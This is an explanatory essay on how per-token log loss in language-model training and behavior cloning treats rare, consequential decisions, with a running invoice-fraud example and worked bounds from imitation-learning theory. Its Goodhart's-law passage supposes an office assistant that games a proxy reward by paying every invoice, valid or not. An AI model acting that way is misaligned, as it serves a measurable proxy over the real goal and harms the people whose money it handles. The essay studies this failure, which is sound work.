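# How Per-Token Log Loss Treats Rare, Consequential Decisions

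## Log loss, imitation and the stakes of a decision

Log loss penalizes a model's prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Developers of large language models minimize it when they train a network to continue human text. Roboticists often minimize it, or a close relative, when they train a machine to copy an operator's movements. The training program averages the penalty over every word or movement in the training data, so a word on which a great deal of money depends has the same weight as a comma. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. The answer bears on a larger dispute in AI safety over whether a system that copies people is safer than one that pursues a goal people have written down for it.

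### Log loss on one sentence

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, its context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a bookkeeper asks whether to pay a supplier and the manager replies "Yes, please pay the invoice". Ignoring the punctuation, and with invented probabilities, the log loss comes out like this:

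| Token that came | Probability the model gave it | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| please | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| pay | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| invoice | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The five losses add up to 3.73 nats, an average of 0.75. For a whole dataset of N tokens, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives the standard formula:

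$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, x for the prompt, y_t for the token at position t and y_{<t} for the tokens before it.

"Please" has the highest loss of any token in the table, though nothing depends on it. "Yes" releases the money, and its loss is about a third as large. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.90 would lower the total loss by 0.41 nats, the same reduction as raising "please" from 0.25 to 0.375, because each change multiplies the probability by 1.5.

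### From tokens to actions

Imitation learning applies the same idea to behavior. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a learner that sees recordings of an expert (the demonstrator), never sees a reward, and has to perform about as well as the expert. People use this approach because it is often easier to show a robot how to grasp a cup than to write a formula for good grasping. Each recording is a series of states (what the demonstrator faced) and actions (what the demonstrator did). A policy is a rule that maps states to probabilities of actions.

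Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Its most basic form minimizes the number of mismatches between predicted and demonstrated actions. The log-loss form instead minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. For continuous movements, many roboticists use squared error, which is equivalent to log loss when the prediction is a Gaussian with fixed variance.

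Language modeling is behavior cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) uses the same notation for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. In language modeling, the next state is the old text with the new token added, whereas a car's next state also depends on the road and the other drivers.

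### Why the best score goes to an exact copy

Log loss, unlike a count of mismatches, is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The idea developed around weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs.

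Suppose a manager approves 80% of a certain kind of invoice and queries the other 20%. A model that gives approval a probability of 0.80 has an expected log loss of 0.50 nats. At 0.95 the expected loss rises to 0.64, because each query now has a loss of three nats, and at 0.50 it is 0.69. Counting mismatches instead favors a policy that always approves, which disagrees with the manager 20% of the time, over one that approves at random in 80% of cases, which disagrees 32% of the time.

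To prove this in general, let q be the demonstrator's distribution and p the model's. The expected loss of p exceeds that of q by the sum of q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)] over the actions a that the demonstrator takes. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since −log x is at least 1 − x, with equality only at x = 1, the sum is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree.

Even the perfect forecast has an expected log loss of 0.50 nats. This is the entropy of the manager's choice, which is the expected log loss of a distribution against itself. Studies of language models usually compute entropy from the model's own predicted distribution, where it measures how spread out the model's prediction is before the next token is known. This entropy can be low even when the loss is high. A model that gives 0.99 to "approve" has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, but its loss is 4.6 nats if the manager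 queries the invoice.

### Goodhart's law and the appeal of copying

The alternative to copying is to define a measure of success and train a system to raise it. The risk is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. This is the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to systems that learn from reward. The designer's reward is usually a proxy, which rises and falls with the true objective over some range of behavior. Optimizing the proxy improves the true objective for a while, but then the correlation breaks and further optimization makes results worse. An office assistant trained on the number of invoices it clears might first work through the backlog and later pay every invoice that arrived, valid or not.

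A copy of a careful bookkeeper seems to avoid this problem, because log loss is lowest when the copy's distribution matches the bookkeeper's, and harder optimization can only bring the two closer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains the appeal of imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry* by saying that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", though he goes on to doubt the idea. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation as a target even for very capable systems, assuming that an advanced imitator will imitate people well.

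*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that any learning objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. Log loss averaged over tokens is one such objective. If a system can achieve a very good average while copying people badly in the decisions that matter most, imitation does not fully escape Goodhart's law.

### What makes a decision consequential

Identifying which moments matter requires a notion of value. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of rewards from that state onward. The value of an action is the same expected sum when that action is taken first and the policy is followed afterwards. The stakes of a decision are the difference between the values of the best and worst available actions. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Amir and Amir used this difference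 in 2018 to measure the importance of a state.

Suppose an office assistant and a supplier exchange 2,000 tokens of email, mostly greetings, delivery dates and thanks, but also a request to send the next payment of 20,000 euros to a new bank account. The assistant always checks such requests, and telephones the supplier. If the request is fraudulent, the assistant would lose 20,000 euros by paying and a few minutes by telephoning. The stakes of that decision are therefore about 20,000 euros, while the stakes of choosing between "Kind regards" and "Best regards" are about zero.

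If a model splits its probability evenly between paying and telephoning, the error adds 0.69 nats at one token, or 0.00035 to the thread's average loss. Multiplying the probability of each of the other 1,999 tokens by 1.01 would lower the total loss by about 20 nats, nearly thirty times as much. A model with both changes would have a lower average loss than a model with neither, but it would send the money half the time.

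Other definitions of a consequential decision pick out different moments, and so give different counts. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action's value with the average action's value instead of the worst action's. Their example is a self-driving car on a highway, which has to slow down at once when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side with little consequence when no vehicles are nearby. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure the worst damage that a small error around the expert's action can do. A driver on an empty highway could always swerve into the barrier, so the gap between the best and worst actions is large almost everywhere on the road, but a small steering error would usually do little damage.

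How high the stakes are also depends on who bears the loss and how quickly. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. He argues that good average performance is then enough, because retraining can correct a system before its errors add up. A large firm might absorb the loss of the stray 20,000 euros and retrain its system, but a small firm might not survive long enough to do so.

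### The worry in three claims

The worry about log loss consists of three testable claims: that the loss weights decisions by how often they occur, that consequential decisions are rare, and that a model therefore fits them worst.

The formula gives every occurrence of a token equal weight, so frequent tokens count for more in total. Ciftci and colleagues criticize this weighting in robotics, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same criticism of training language models on worked solutions. But occurrences do not all affect training equally. The correction that log loss applies to the score of the actual token is proportional to one minus its probability: 0.40 for "Yes" in the table, 0.20 for "the". As a model learns its common, predictable tokens, their corrections shrink, while a rare token that it still predicts badly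 gets a nearly full correction each time it appears. Tokens that nobody could predict, such as the choice between "Kind" and "Best", also keep producing corrections, but these cancel on average once the model has the proportions right.

There is decent support for the claim that consequential decisions are rare, at least within a single task. Huang and colleagues observe that in most states of many tasks, the outcome is similar whatever the robot does. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) likewise reports that whether one of the company's language models reaches a correct solution often depends on a small number of tokens. But "rare" can mean either a small share of each task or few examples overall. In the video game Pong, which Huang and colleagues used in a user study, the paddle's movement matters when the ball has almost reached it. Such moments are a small part of any rally,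 but a long recording contains thousands of them, so a learner sees plenty. A fraudulent change of bank details might appear in one thread out of ten thousand, which would leave the learner short of examples.

A rare decision can be easy to predict, so the other two claims don't imply that models fit consequential decisions worst. Almost every driver, for example, brakes when the car in front does. Huang and colleagues offer low entropy as an alternative definition of a critical state, one in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions, though they found the definition by value more reliable in practice. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) similarly argues that high entropy tends to mark places where many words would do, and that mistakes at low-entropy positions can be the critical ones. The pivotal tokens in Microsoft's report fit this picture less well. They are often choices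 that make the model less likely to succeed rather than outright errors, and a good demonstrator's choice at those points may not be easy to predict. The overlap among hard, rare and consequential tokens therefore has to be measured.

### Where the problem disappears

At the exact optimum of log loss, none of this matters. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that under a strictly proper rule, the average loss over all contexts is at its minimum only if the model has the right distribution in every context, except for a set of contexts with probability zero. A kind of thread that appears once in ten thousand has a probability above zero, so the model must get it right too. A perfect imitator of the office assistant therefore telephones the supplier every time, because any error there would raise the average loss slightly with no gain elsewhere to offset it.

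The dispute concerns models that fall short of this. Foster and colleagues mostly assume that the policies available to the learner include the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when they don't, which is known as misspecification or limited capacity, and give the distribution of all text on the internet as an example of something a limited model cannot represent. Learning from a finite set of recordings also leaves errors. Once some error is unavoidable, the choice of penalty matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper scoring rules rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

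Christiano's Arbital essay gives an example of how badly imitation can go. A human stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the human does. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Log loss gives the same result. If the robot has a tiny fixed probability ε of a fast stack (at zero, its loss would be infinite whatever else it did), its expected loss is −0.95 log ε − 0.05 log q, where q is its probability of failing as the human fails. The human never stacks slowly, so the loss has no term for slow, successful stacking, and it is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to knocking the blocks down.

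## What the loss formula implies when a model cannot fit everything

Christiano's robot drops the blocks because log loss depends only on how well the robot matches the human's movements, while the people who want the blocks stacked care about the result. An imperfect copy's excess log loss and the value it loses are both sums over the contexts the demonstrator meets, but only the sum for value includes how much is at stake in each context.

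### Two sums over the same contexts

Let d(x) be the share of the demonstrator's tokens or steps that come in context x. Let q(a|x) and p(a|x) be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the model give to action a there. The model's excess log loss per step, beyond the demonstrator's own entropy, is

$$\sum_x d(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(x), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(x)=\sum_a q(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}$$

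KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the model's in context x, so it is zero only where the two distributions are identical.

The matching formula for value is the performance difference lemma, which researchers usually credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Compared with the demonstrator, the model loses this much value per step:

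$$\sum_x d(x)\,G(x), \qquad G(x)=\sum_a \big[q(a\mid x)-p(a\mid x)\big]\,Q(x,a)$$

Q(x,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in context x and leaving every later choice to the model. G(x), the value gap, is how much the expected reward increases if the demonstrator makes this one choice instead of the model.

One proof of the lemma considers a task of T steps in which the demonstrator makes the first h choices and the model makes the rest. Lowering h by one hands a single choice to the model, in a context the demonstrator has reached, and lowers the value, on average, by the value gap. After T handovers the model is doing the whole task, so these T reductions add up to the whole difference in value. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives an equivalent proof that expands the difference one step at a time.

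The lemma also has a mirror-image version, which sums over the contexts that the model reaches and values each action as if the demonstrator carried on afterwards. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) derives methods from both versions. The version above uses the same contexts and frequencies as log loss, which makes the two easy to compare. However, its values depend on how well the model acts later, so each slip does more harm when the model recovers poorly.

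The value gap is at most the stakes multiplied by the share of probability that the model has moved to other actions. If the stakes are zero, as in the choice between "Kind regards" and "Best regards", the gap is zero however badly the model predicts the choice. The KL divergence does not depend on the stakes. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) makes the same point about behavior cloning, which fits the demonstrator's whole distribution, including arbitrary choices among equally good actions. The value gap can also be negative if the model avoids some of the demonstrator's mistakes, whereas any departure from the demonstrator adds to log loss.

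A learner that knew Q could ignore the arbitrary choices and focus on the rest. But recordings show only what the demonstrator did, not what the alternatives would have been worth. Viano and colleagues propose a method that learns values by querying the expert about situations the learner itself reaches. In their simulations, its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also prove that, without stronger assumptions, a learner that has only recordings needs an amount of data that grows with the number of contexts or the complexity of the expert's policy.

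### One decision in a million tokens

Suppose a request to change a supplier's bank account comes up once per million tokens. The demonstrator always makes the safe choice and telephones, but the model again splits its probability evenly between telephoning and paying. The excess loss on that decision is 0.69 nats, which adds 0.0000007 nats to the average loss per token.

If a punctuation mark such as the comma makes up 4% of the text, lowering the model's loss on it by 0.001 nats lowers the average loss by 0.00004 nats. That is about 58 times the reduction from getting the payment decision exactly right.

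The ranking changes when the improvements are measured in money. Where the demonstrator always puts a comma, a gain of 0.001 nats means raising its probability from 0.999 to 1. With 40,000 commas per million tokens, that prevents 40 mistakes. If each mistake causes one cent's worth of annoyance, the improvement is worth 40 cents. The payment error costs 20,000 euros and happens half the time, so preventing it is worth 10,000 euros per million tokens. A missing comma would have to cost 250 euros for the two improvements to be worth the same. Each nat of loss removed saves about 14,400 euros on the payment decision, compared with one cent on the commas.

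### A wrong turn counts once

Log loss also leaves out what happens after a mistake. In training, each token is scored given the demonstrator's actual text up to that point. If the demonstrator wrote "I will telephone first", the model's next predictions follow from that sentence, even if the model had given paying a higher probability. The loss penalizes that one prediction, but not the emails, apologies and bank charges that would have followed from paying.

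Swamy and colleagues describe a standard example called CLIFF, in which a single wrong action traps the learner in a bad state until the task ends. Suppose the learner takes that action at the start with probability ε and, if it does, loses one unit of reward at every step from then on. Over T steps it loses εT units on average. Its log loss is −log(1−ε), or roughly ε, at the first step and zero afterwards. With ε at 1% and T at 1,000, the learner loses ten units of reward on average, but its average log loss is 0.00001 nats per step. Doubling the length of the task would double the lost reward and halve the average log loss.

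It makes sense to count the error once because the learner makes only one bad choice. The performance difference lemma also counts it once, but its single term includes a value gap that covers the rest of the task, so the term grows with how long the error's consequences last.

### Dividing a fixed budget of capacity

If a model has too little capacity to remove both the comma error and the payment error, some error must remain. A simple calculation illustrates where it would remain under log loss, though real networks do not divide up their parameters so neatly.

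Suppose the demonstrator's behavior consists of several kinds of decision, that kind i has frequency f_i, and that each kind requires a separate skill. Spending capacity c_i on a skill reduces the excess loss on those decisions from E to E·exp(−c_i). The capacities must add up to a fixed budget. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_i f_i\,E\,e^{-c_i}$$

An extra unit of capacity for kind i lowers this total at the rate f_i E exp(−c_i). At the best split, that rate must be the same number λ for every kind that receives any capacity, because otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would lower the total further. The error left in each of these kinds is therefore

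$$E\,e^{-c_i} = \frac{\lambda}{f_i}$$

The remaining error is inversely proportional to frequency, so a decision that is a hundred times rarer ends up with a hundred times the error. If f_i E is below λ, even the first unit of capacity would reduce the loss less there than elsewhere, so that kind of decision gets no capacity. This solution is closely related to reverse water-filling in data compression.

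Multiplying each frequency f_i by s_i, the harm from one mistake, accounts for the stakes. (When the error is small, one nat of excess loss corresponds to about one expected mistake, so s_i is also roughly the harm per nat.) The remaining error is then inversely proportional to f_i s_i. The table compares the two splits for three kinds of decision, using invented values of s_i, a starting error of 0.69 nats for each kind, and a budget of ten units.

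| Decision | Times per million tokens | Cost of a mistake (euros) | Error left, split by frequency (nats) | Error left, split by frequency × cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.156 |
| Delivery date | 400 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Changed bank account | 1 | 20,000 | 0.693 | 0.003 |

Splitting the units by frequency gives 7.3 to commas, 2.7 to delivery dates and none to bank accounts, which the model still gets right only half the time. Its mistakes cost about 10,090 euros per million tokens. Splitting by both frequency and stakes gives 1.5 units to commas, 3.1 to delivery dates and 5.4 to bank accounts, and the cost falls to about 180 euros. This second model omits roughly one comma in seven, and its excess log loss is 164 times as high as the first model's. A developer who compared the two by average loss would therefore reject the model whose mistakes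 cost less.

Under plain log loss, the bank-account decision would start to receive capacity once the budget passed 16.6 units, and any further increase would reduce its error. A larger model could therefore solve the problem without a change to the loss.

The exact result also depends on how quickly error falls as capacity increases. If error fell as a power of capacity, such as 1/c, even the rarest decisions would get a little capacity, because the first small amount would greatly reduce error on any decision. Rare decisions would still keep more error than common ones, but the error would rise less steeply with rarity.

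*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar analysis to language models. It compares a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever adds the most value per unit of space. In the paper's theory, the training data mixes random facts, such as people's birth dates, with ordinary web text. Each unit of capacity used for a fact lowers the loss in proportion to that fact's frequency, until the model has learned the fact completely. Each additional unit used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before. Capacity therefore goes first to web text, and goes to the facts only once the gain from web text has fallen to the gain from learning them. A small increase in model size may then take a model from knowing almost none of the facts to knowing most of them.

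If the loss on web text falls as capacity to the power −α, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where M is the model's capacity. With α at 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would learn facts that are about twenty times rarer. The condition contains frequency and capacity but no stakes, so an ideal learner of this kind would ignore a fact below the threshold even if a life depended on it.

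### Shared skills

Both calculations assume that capacity used to learn one thing does not help with another. Gu and colleagues assume explicitly that the facts and the web text share no information. This is reasonable for random birth dates, but less so for decisions. Spotting a suspicious payment request requires understanding the email and knowing something about fraud, and a model can learn much of that from news stories, novels and banks' warnings to customers.

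If several kinds of decision use the same skill, their frequencies add up. In the example above, a skill would start to receive capacity once the decisions that depend on it came up about 27 times per million tokens in total. The bank-account decision comes up only once per million tokens, but the model would get better at it if the other 26 or more were ordinary cases of noticing that something in a message doesn't fit.

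Sharing can also make predictions in rare cases worse. A model might learn from thousands of genuine invoices that a polite request from a known supplier leads to payment, and apply the same rule to the fraudulent one. If it gave telephoning a probability of 0.01, its loss at that decision would be 4.6 nats, much worse than a coin toss, but this would add only 0.0000046 nats to the average over a million tokens. Whether common cases help or hurt depends on how closely the right action in the rare case resembles the right action in the common ones, which the log loss formula does not determine.

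### Weights on contexts and weights on actions

One remedy is to multiply the loss by a weight so that important decisions count more. The effect depends on whether the weight is based on the situation or on the action taken.

Suppose the weight w(x) depends only on the context and is always positive. The excess loss becomes

$$\sum_x d(x)\,w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(x)$$

Every term is still at least zero, and all of them are zero when p equals q in every context, so the demonstrator's distribution is still optimal whatever the weights. Tian (2024) uses the same argument in *Lecture 3* to show that a true model stays optimal when the mix of contexts changes. Giving a context a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as making it occur 1,000 times as often.

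When a model cannot reach the optimum, the weights determine how its error is divided among the cases. For example, a model that cannot tell a genuine invoice from a fraudulent request has to give telephoning the same probability in both cases. If there are 999 genuine invoices for each fraudulent request, and the demonstrator telephones only about the fraudulent ones, plain log loss is lowest at a probability of 0.001. With a weight of 999 on the fraudulent requests, it is lowest at 0.5. A model that could tell the two apart would give telephoning a probability of one for fraudulent requests and zero for genuine invoices, with or without the weight.

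*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analyzes how to fit a model to one mix of contexts and use it on another. With large samples, if the model cannot represent the truth, the best weight for each context is its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the data. Equal weights are best if the model can represent the truth, and with moderate amounts of data the best weights lie in between. By the same reasoning, weighting by stakes should help a model that is too limited to fit everything, but could make a model less accurate if its only limitation is a lack of data.

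A weight that depends on the action changes the target itself. In a given context, the expected loss is then

$$-\sum_a q(a)\,w(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Dividing the products q(a)w(a) by their total turns them into a probability distribution, r(a). The expected loss is the total multiplied by the log loss of p against r, so it is lowest when p equals r:

$$p(a)=\frac{q(a)\,w(a)}{\sum_b q(b)\,w(b)}$$

The manager approves 80% of a certain kind of invoice and queries 20%. If a developer gives queries a weight of four because missing one is costly, the ideal model queries half the invoices, far more than the manager it was meant to copy. The weight has no effect in a context where the demonstrator always does the same thing, because a single certain action is still certain after weighting and normalizing. In practice, though, a weight on the word "telephone" would also apply in every context where telephoning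 is one of several options.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give the corresponding result for weather and economic forecasts, which they credit to Gneiting and Ranjan. They also show by simulation how misleading such weights can be. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 standard deviations too high. Over all 10,000 observations, the ideal forecaster had a mean log loss of 1.22, and the extremist 5.90. When they counted only the largest 5% of observations, giving the rest zero weight, the extremist had the lower mean loss, at 1.88 compared with 2.30 for the ideal forecaster.

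Some weighted scores avoid this, including the censored likelihood score, which Lerch and colleagues examine. If telephoning were the action of interest, the model's loss would depend on the probability it gave to telephoning when the demonstrator telephoned, and otherwise on the total probability it gave to all other actions, regardless of which one occurred. A choice between "Kind regards" and "Best regards" would then not affect the loss, but the model would still have to get the probability of telephoning right. With this score, again focused on the largest observations, the ideal forecaster beat the extremist by 0.16 to 2.21. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, however, weighted scores were no better than plain log loss at distinguishing a true distribution from a false one.

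### The costs built into log loss

Even for a single yes-or-no question, log loss implies an assumption about costs. Suppose an unnecessary phone call costs 5 euros and a fraudulent payment costs 20,000. To minimize the expected cost, the assistant should call whenever the probability of fraud is above 5/20,005, or about 0.00025. If we rescale the two costs to add up to one, the unnecessary call costs c, the missed fraud costs 1 − c, and the threshold for calling is c.

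For any c between zero and one, this defines a cost-weighted error. A model incurs a cost of c if it puts the probability of fraud above c and there is no fraud, and a cost of 1 − c if it puts the probability at or below c and there is one. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a mixture of these errors. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, list the mixtures for common scores. For log loss, the density, which is the weight on the error with threshold c, is

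$$\frac{1}{c(1-c)}$$

A short calculation confirms it. If fraud occurs and the model gave it probability p, the model has made an error at every threshold from p to one. Adding up the costs gives

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,\frac{1}{c(1-c)}\,dc=\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\log p$$

which is the log loss. The same calculation for an honest request gives −log(1−p).

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) proposes that the density at a threshold c should equal the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the decision's expected stakes. Squared error has a constant density, which suits someone who expects every threshold to matter equally. The density of log loss is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 4,000 at 0.00025. Log loss therefore gives heavy weight to decisions where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, which is an advantage when a small chance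 of disaster should change what people do.

But the mixture is the same for every question, and Levinstein notes that the right one varies. For a house fire, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a lot to someone deciding how much to pay for insurance, while the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below about one half. Log loss gives the thresholds between one in ten million and one in a million almost three times as much total weight as those between 0.4 and 0.6, whether the question is about fire, rain or a comma. A context weight can raise or lower the total for a given question, but it does not change the proportions within the mixture.

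The mixture also matters only if the model is imperfect. Buja and colleagues show that a model that cannot get all the probabilities right may still separate the cases well at any one threshold, though each threshold may need a different fit. Minimizing log loss produces a single compromise across all thresholds. They warn that the emphasis log loss places on both extremes can lead to poor decisions at both ends, and they suggest choosing a proper score whose density peaks near the threshold of interest. They expected this to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible ones.

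## What log-loss imitation guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

The models in the previous section were too small to copy the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove that if a model is large enough, training it on a finite set of recordings brings its expected payoff close to the demonstrator's, no matter where in the task the high-stakes decisions occur. This is the strongest theoretical answer to the worry about log loss. The strength of this guarantee depends on how many recordings contain the consequential decision and on whether the model can represent the demonstrator.

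### A guarantee for every payoff

The guarantee compares whole sequences instead of single tokens. Let P(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces the complete sequence τ of contexts and actions, and let P̂(τ) be the probability that the model produces it when acting alone. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

$$D^2=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{\hat P(\tau)}\right)^2$$

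It is zero if the distributions are identical and two if they have no sequence in common. (Some authors halve it.)

Suppose the learner has a class Π of |Π| policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and picks the policy with the lowest log loss on n recorded sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The numerator contains the complexity of the policy class, log(|Π|/δ), because a learner with more policies to choose from needs more recordings to tell them apart. Task length does not appear, although a longer task may need a more complex class.

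Let R be the range of the total payoff, the most that one sequence can earn over another. If the demonstrator is deterministic, which means always taking the same action in the same context, the model's expected payoff falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$4R\,D^2$$

If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the shortfall is at most R·D, a bound that Rohatgi and colleagues use. This bound is weaker because small differences between random policies are hard to detect. Suppose a payoff of R depends on a choice that the demonstrator makes half the time and the model makes 49% of the time. The shortfall is 1% of R, but D² is 0.0001. If the demonstrator always makes the choice and the model makes it 99% of the time, the shortfall is still 1% of R, but D² is about 0.01, a hundred times as large.

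Both bounds hold for every payoff function with range R, including ones nobody has written down, and the stakes affect them only through R. The bounds would hold even if an adversary made the entire payoff depend on the token the model predicts worst.

### Long tasks and recoverable mistakes

Older theory gave weaker guarantees for long tasks. One standard bound, which Foster and colleagues trace to Ross and Bagnell (2010), multiplies the average mismatch rate by R and by the number of steps, because one mistake can lead a model into unfamiliar contexts where it makes more mistakes.

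The newer proof avoids the extra factor by using only the first disagreement. A model and a deterministic demonstrator encounter the same contexts until they first choose differently, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Everything after that disagreement can add at most R to the shortfall. The shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of at least one disagreement, and that chance is at most 4D².

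In the CLIFF example, the model had a 1% chance of taking a ruinous first action and lost ten units on average as a result. D² is about 0.01 and R is 1,000, so the bound is 40 units. The guarantee depends on the log loss of the whole sequence, which is 0.01 nats, not on the tiny average per step.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with imitators that had the same network design as their demonstrators. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the length of the task and rescaled the payoff to keep its range fixed. The shortfall hardly changed with length, though it shrank slightly in Beamrider. It grew with length in a third task, where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. This result does not contradict the theory, because the demonstrator's network also became more complex as the strings got longer.

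The recoverability parameter, μ, is the largest drop in reward that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator makes every later choice. It is small when a driver who drifts slightly can steer back, and close to R when a mistake could send the car over a cliff. Although μ resembles the stakes of a decision, it is a single number for the whole task, set by the worst mistake possible at any point.

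Recoverability affects the standard bound for DAgger, an algorithm in which the model acts and the demonstrator then labels the contexts it reached. That bound is proportional to μ times the number of steps, H, while the log-loss bound is proportional to R. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each worth at most one unit. If a mistake loses at most one unit, both factors are 1,000. If one mistake can lose everything, DAgger's factor rises to a million and the log-loss factor stays at 1,000. Foster and colleagues also prove that even when μ is one, no algorithm can improve on the log-loss bound by more than a constant factor for every class of policies.

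Recoverability helps more when the demonstrator's choices are random. For that case Foster and colleagues give a finer bound, whose leading term is

$$\sqrt{6\sigma^2D^2}$$

where σ² is the variance in payoff that comes from the demonstrator's own random choices. If no single action raises or lowers the expected payoff by more than one unit, compared with the demonstrator's average choice, σ² is at most H. In the 1,000-step task with D² at 0.0002, the simple bound R·D is 14 units and this leading term is 1.1. A second term, roughly R·D² times a logarithm, remains.

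### One decision in 10,000

Take a class with a complexity of 1,000 and ten million recorded email threads. Then

$$D^2\le\frac{2\times1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.0002,\qquad D\le\sqrt{0.0002}\approx0.014$$

The model's expected payoff is within about 1.4% of the payoff's range from the demonstrator's. If the range is 20,000 euros, the difference is at most 283 euros per thread, or 16 euros with the tighter bound for a deterministic demonstrator.

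Now suppose that one thread in 10,000 contains a fraudulent request to change a bank account. The demonstrator always telephones, the model always pays, and they behave identically in every other thread. The demonstrator gives a total probability of 0.0001 to sequences that the model never produces, and the model gives 0.0001 to sequences that the demonstrator never produces. Hence

$$D^2=\left(\sqrt{0.0001}-0\right)^2+\left(0-\sqrt{0.0001}\right)^2=0.0002$$

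The square roots apply to each sequence separately, but the total is the same. The model makes the wrong decision on every fraud and is still within the bound. Frauds are so rare that its average loss is only two euros per thread.

More generally, the bound permits complete failure on a decision that occurs in a fraction p of recordings if p is at most the complexity divided by n. With a complexity of 1,000, the decision must appear in about a thousand recordings before the bound rules out that failure, however many other recordings there are. If the decision occurs in one recording per million, the learner would need about a billion recordings.

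The bound describes the worst case, and training will often do better. Ten million threads would contain about a thousand frauds. The demonstrator is deterministic, so its own policy has zero log loss. That policy belongs to the class, so the chosen model must also have zero loss, which means it telephones in every recorded fraud. But a class of complexity 1,000 can contain every possible combination of answers to about 1,400 yes-or-no questions, so a model from it could memorize the recorded frauds and still pay the next one.

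A decision that is rare within each task is much safer. If every thread contains one decisive token among 2,000, the ten million recordings hold ten million examples of it. A model of a deterministic demonstrator then departs from the demonstrator in at most 0.08% of threads, so it gets the decisive token wrong in no more than that share. The guarantee is therefore much more reassuring about decisive tokens in long texts than about situations that rarely occur.

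A complexity of 1,000 is also small. For linear policies, Foster and colleagues show that D² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of parameters divided by n. If a network with a billion parameters had a complexity of a billion, ten million recordings would give a bound of 200 on D², which can never exceed two. Large networks often learn from far less data than their parameter count suggests, but with a complexity that high, the formula alone gives no useful threshold for rare decisions.

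### Imperfect demonstrators and continuous actions

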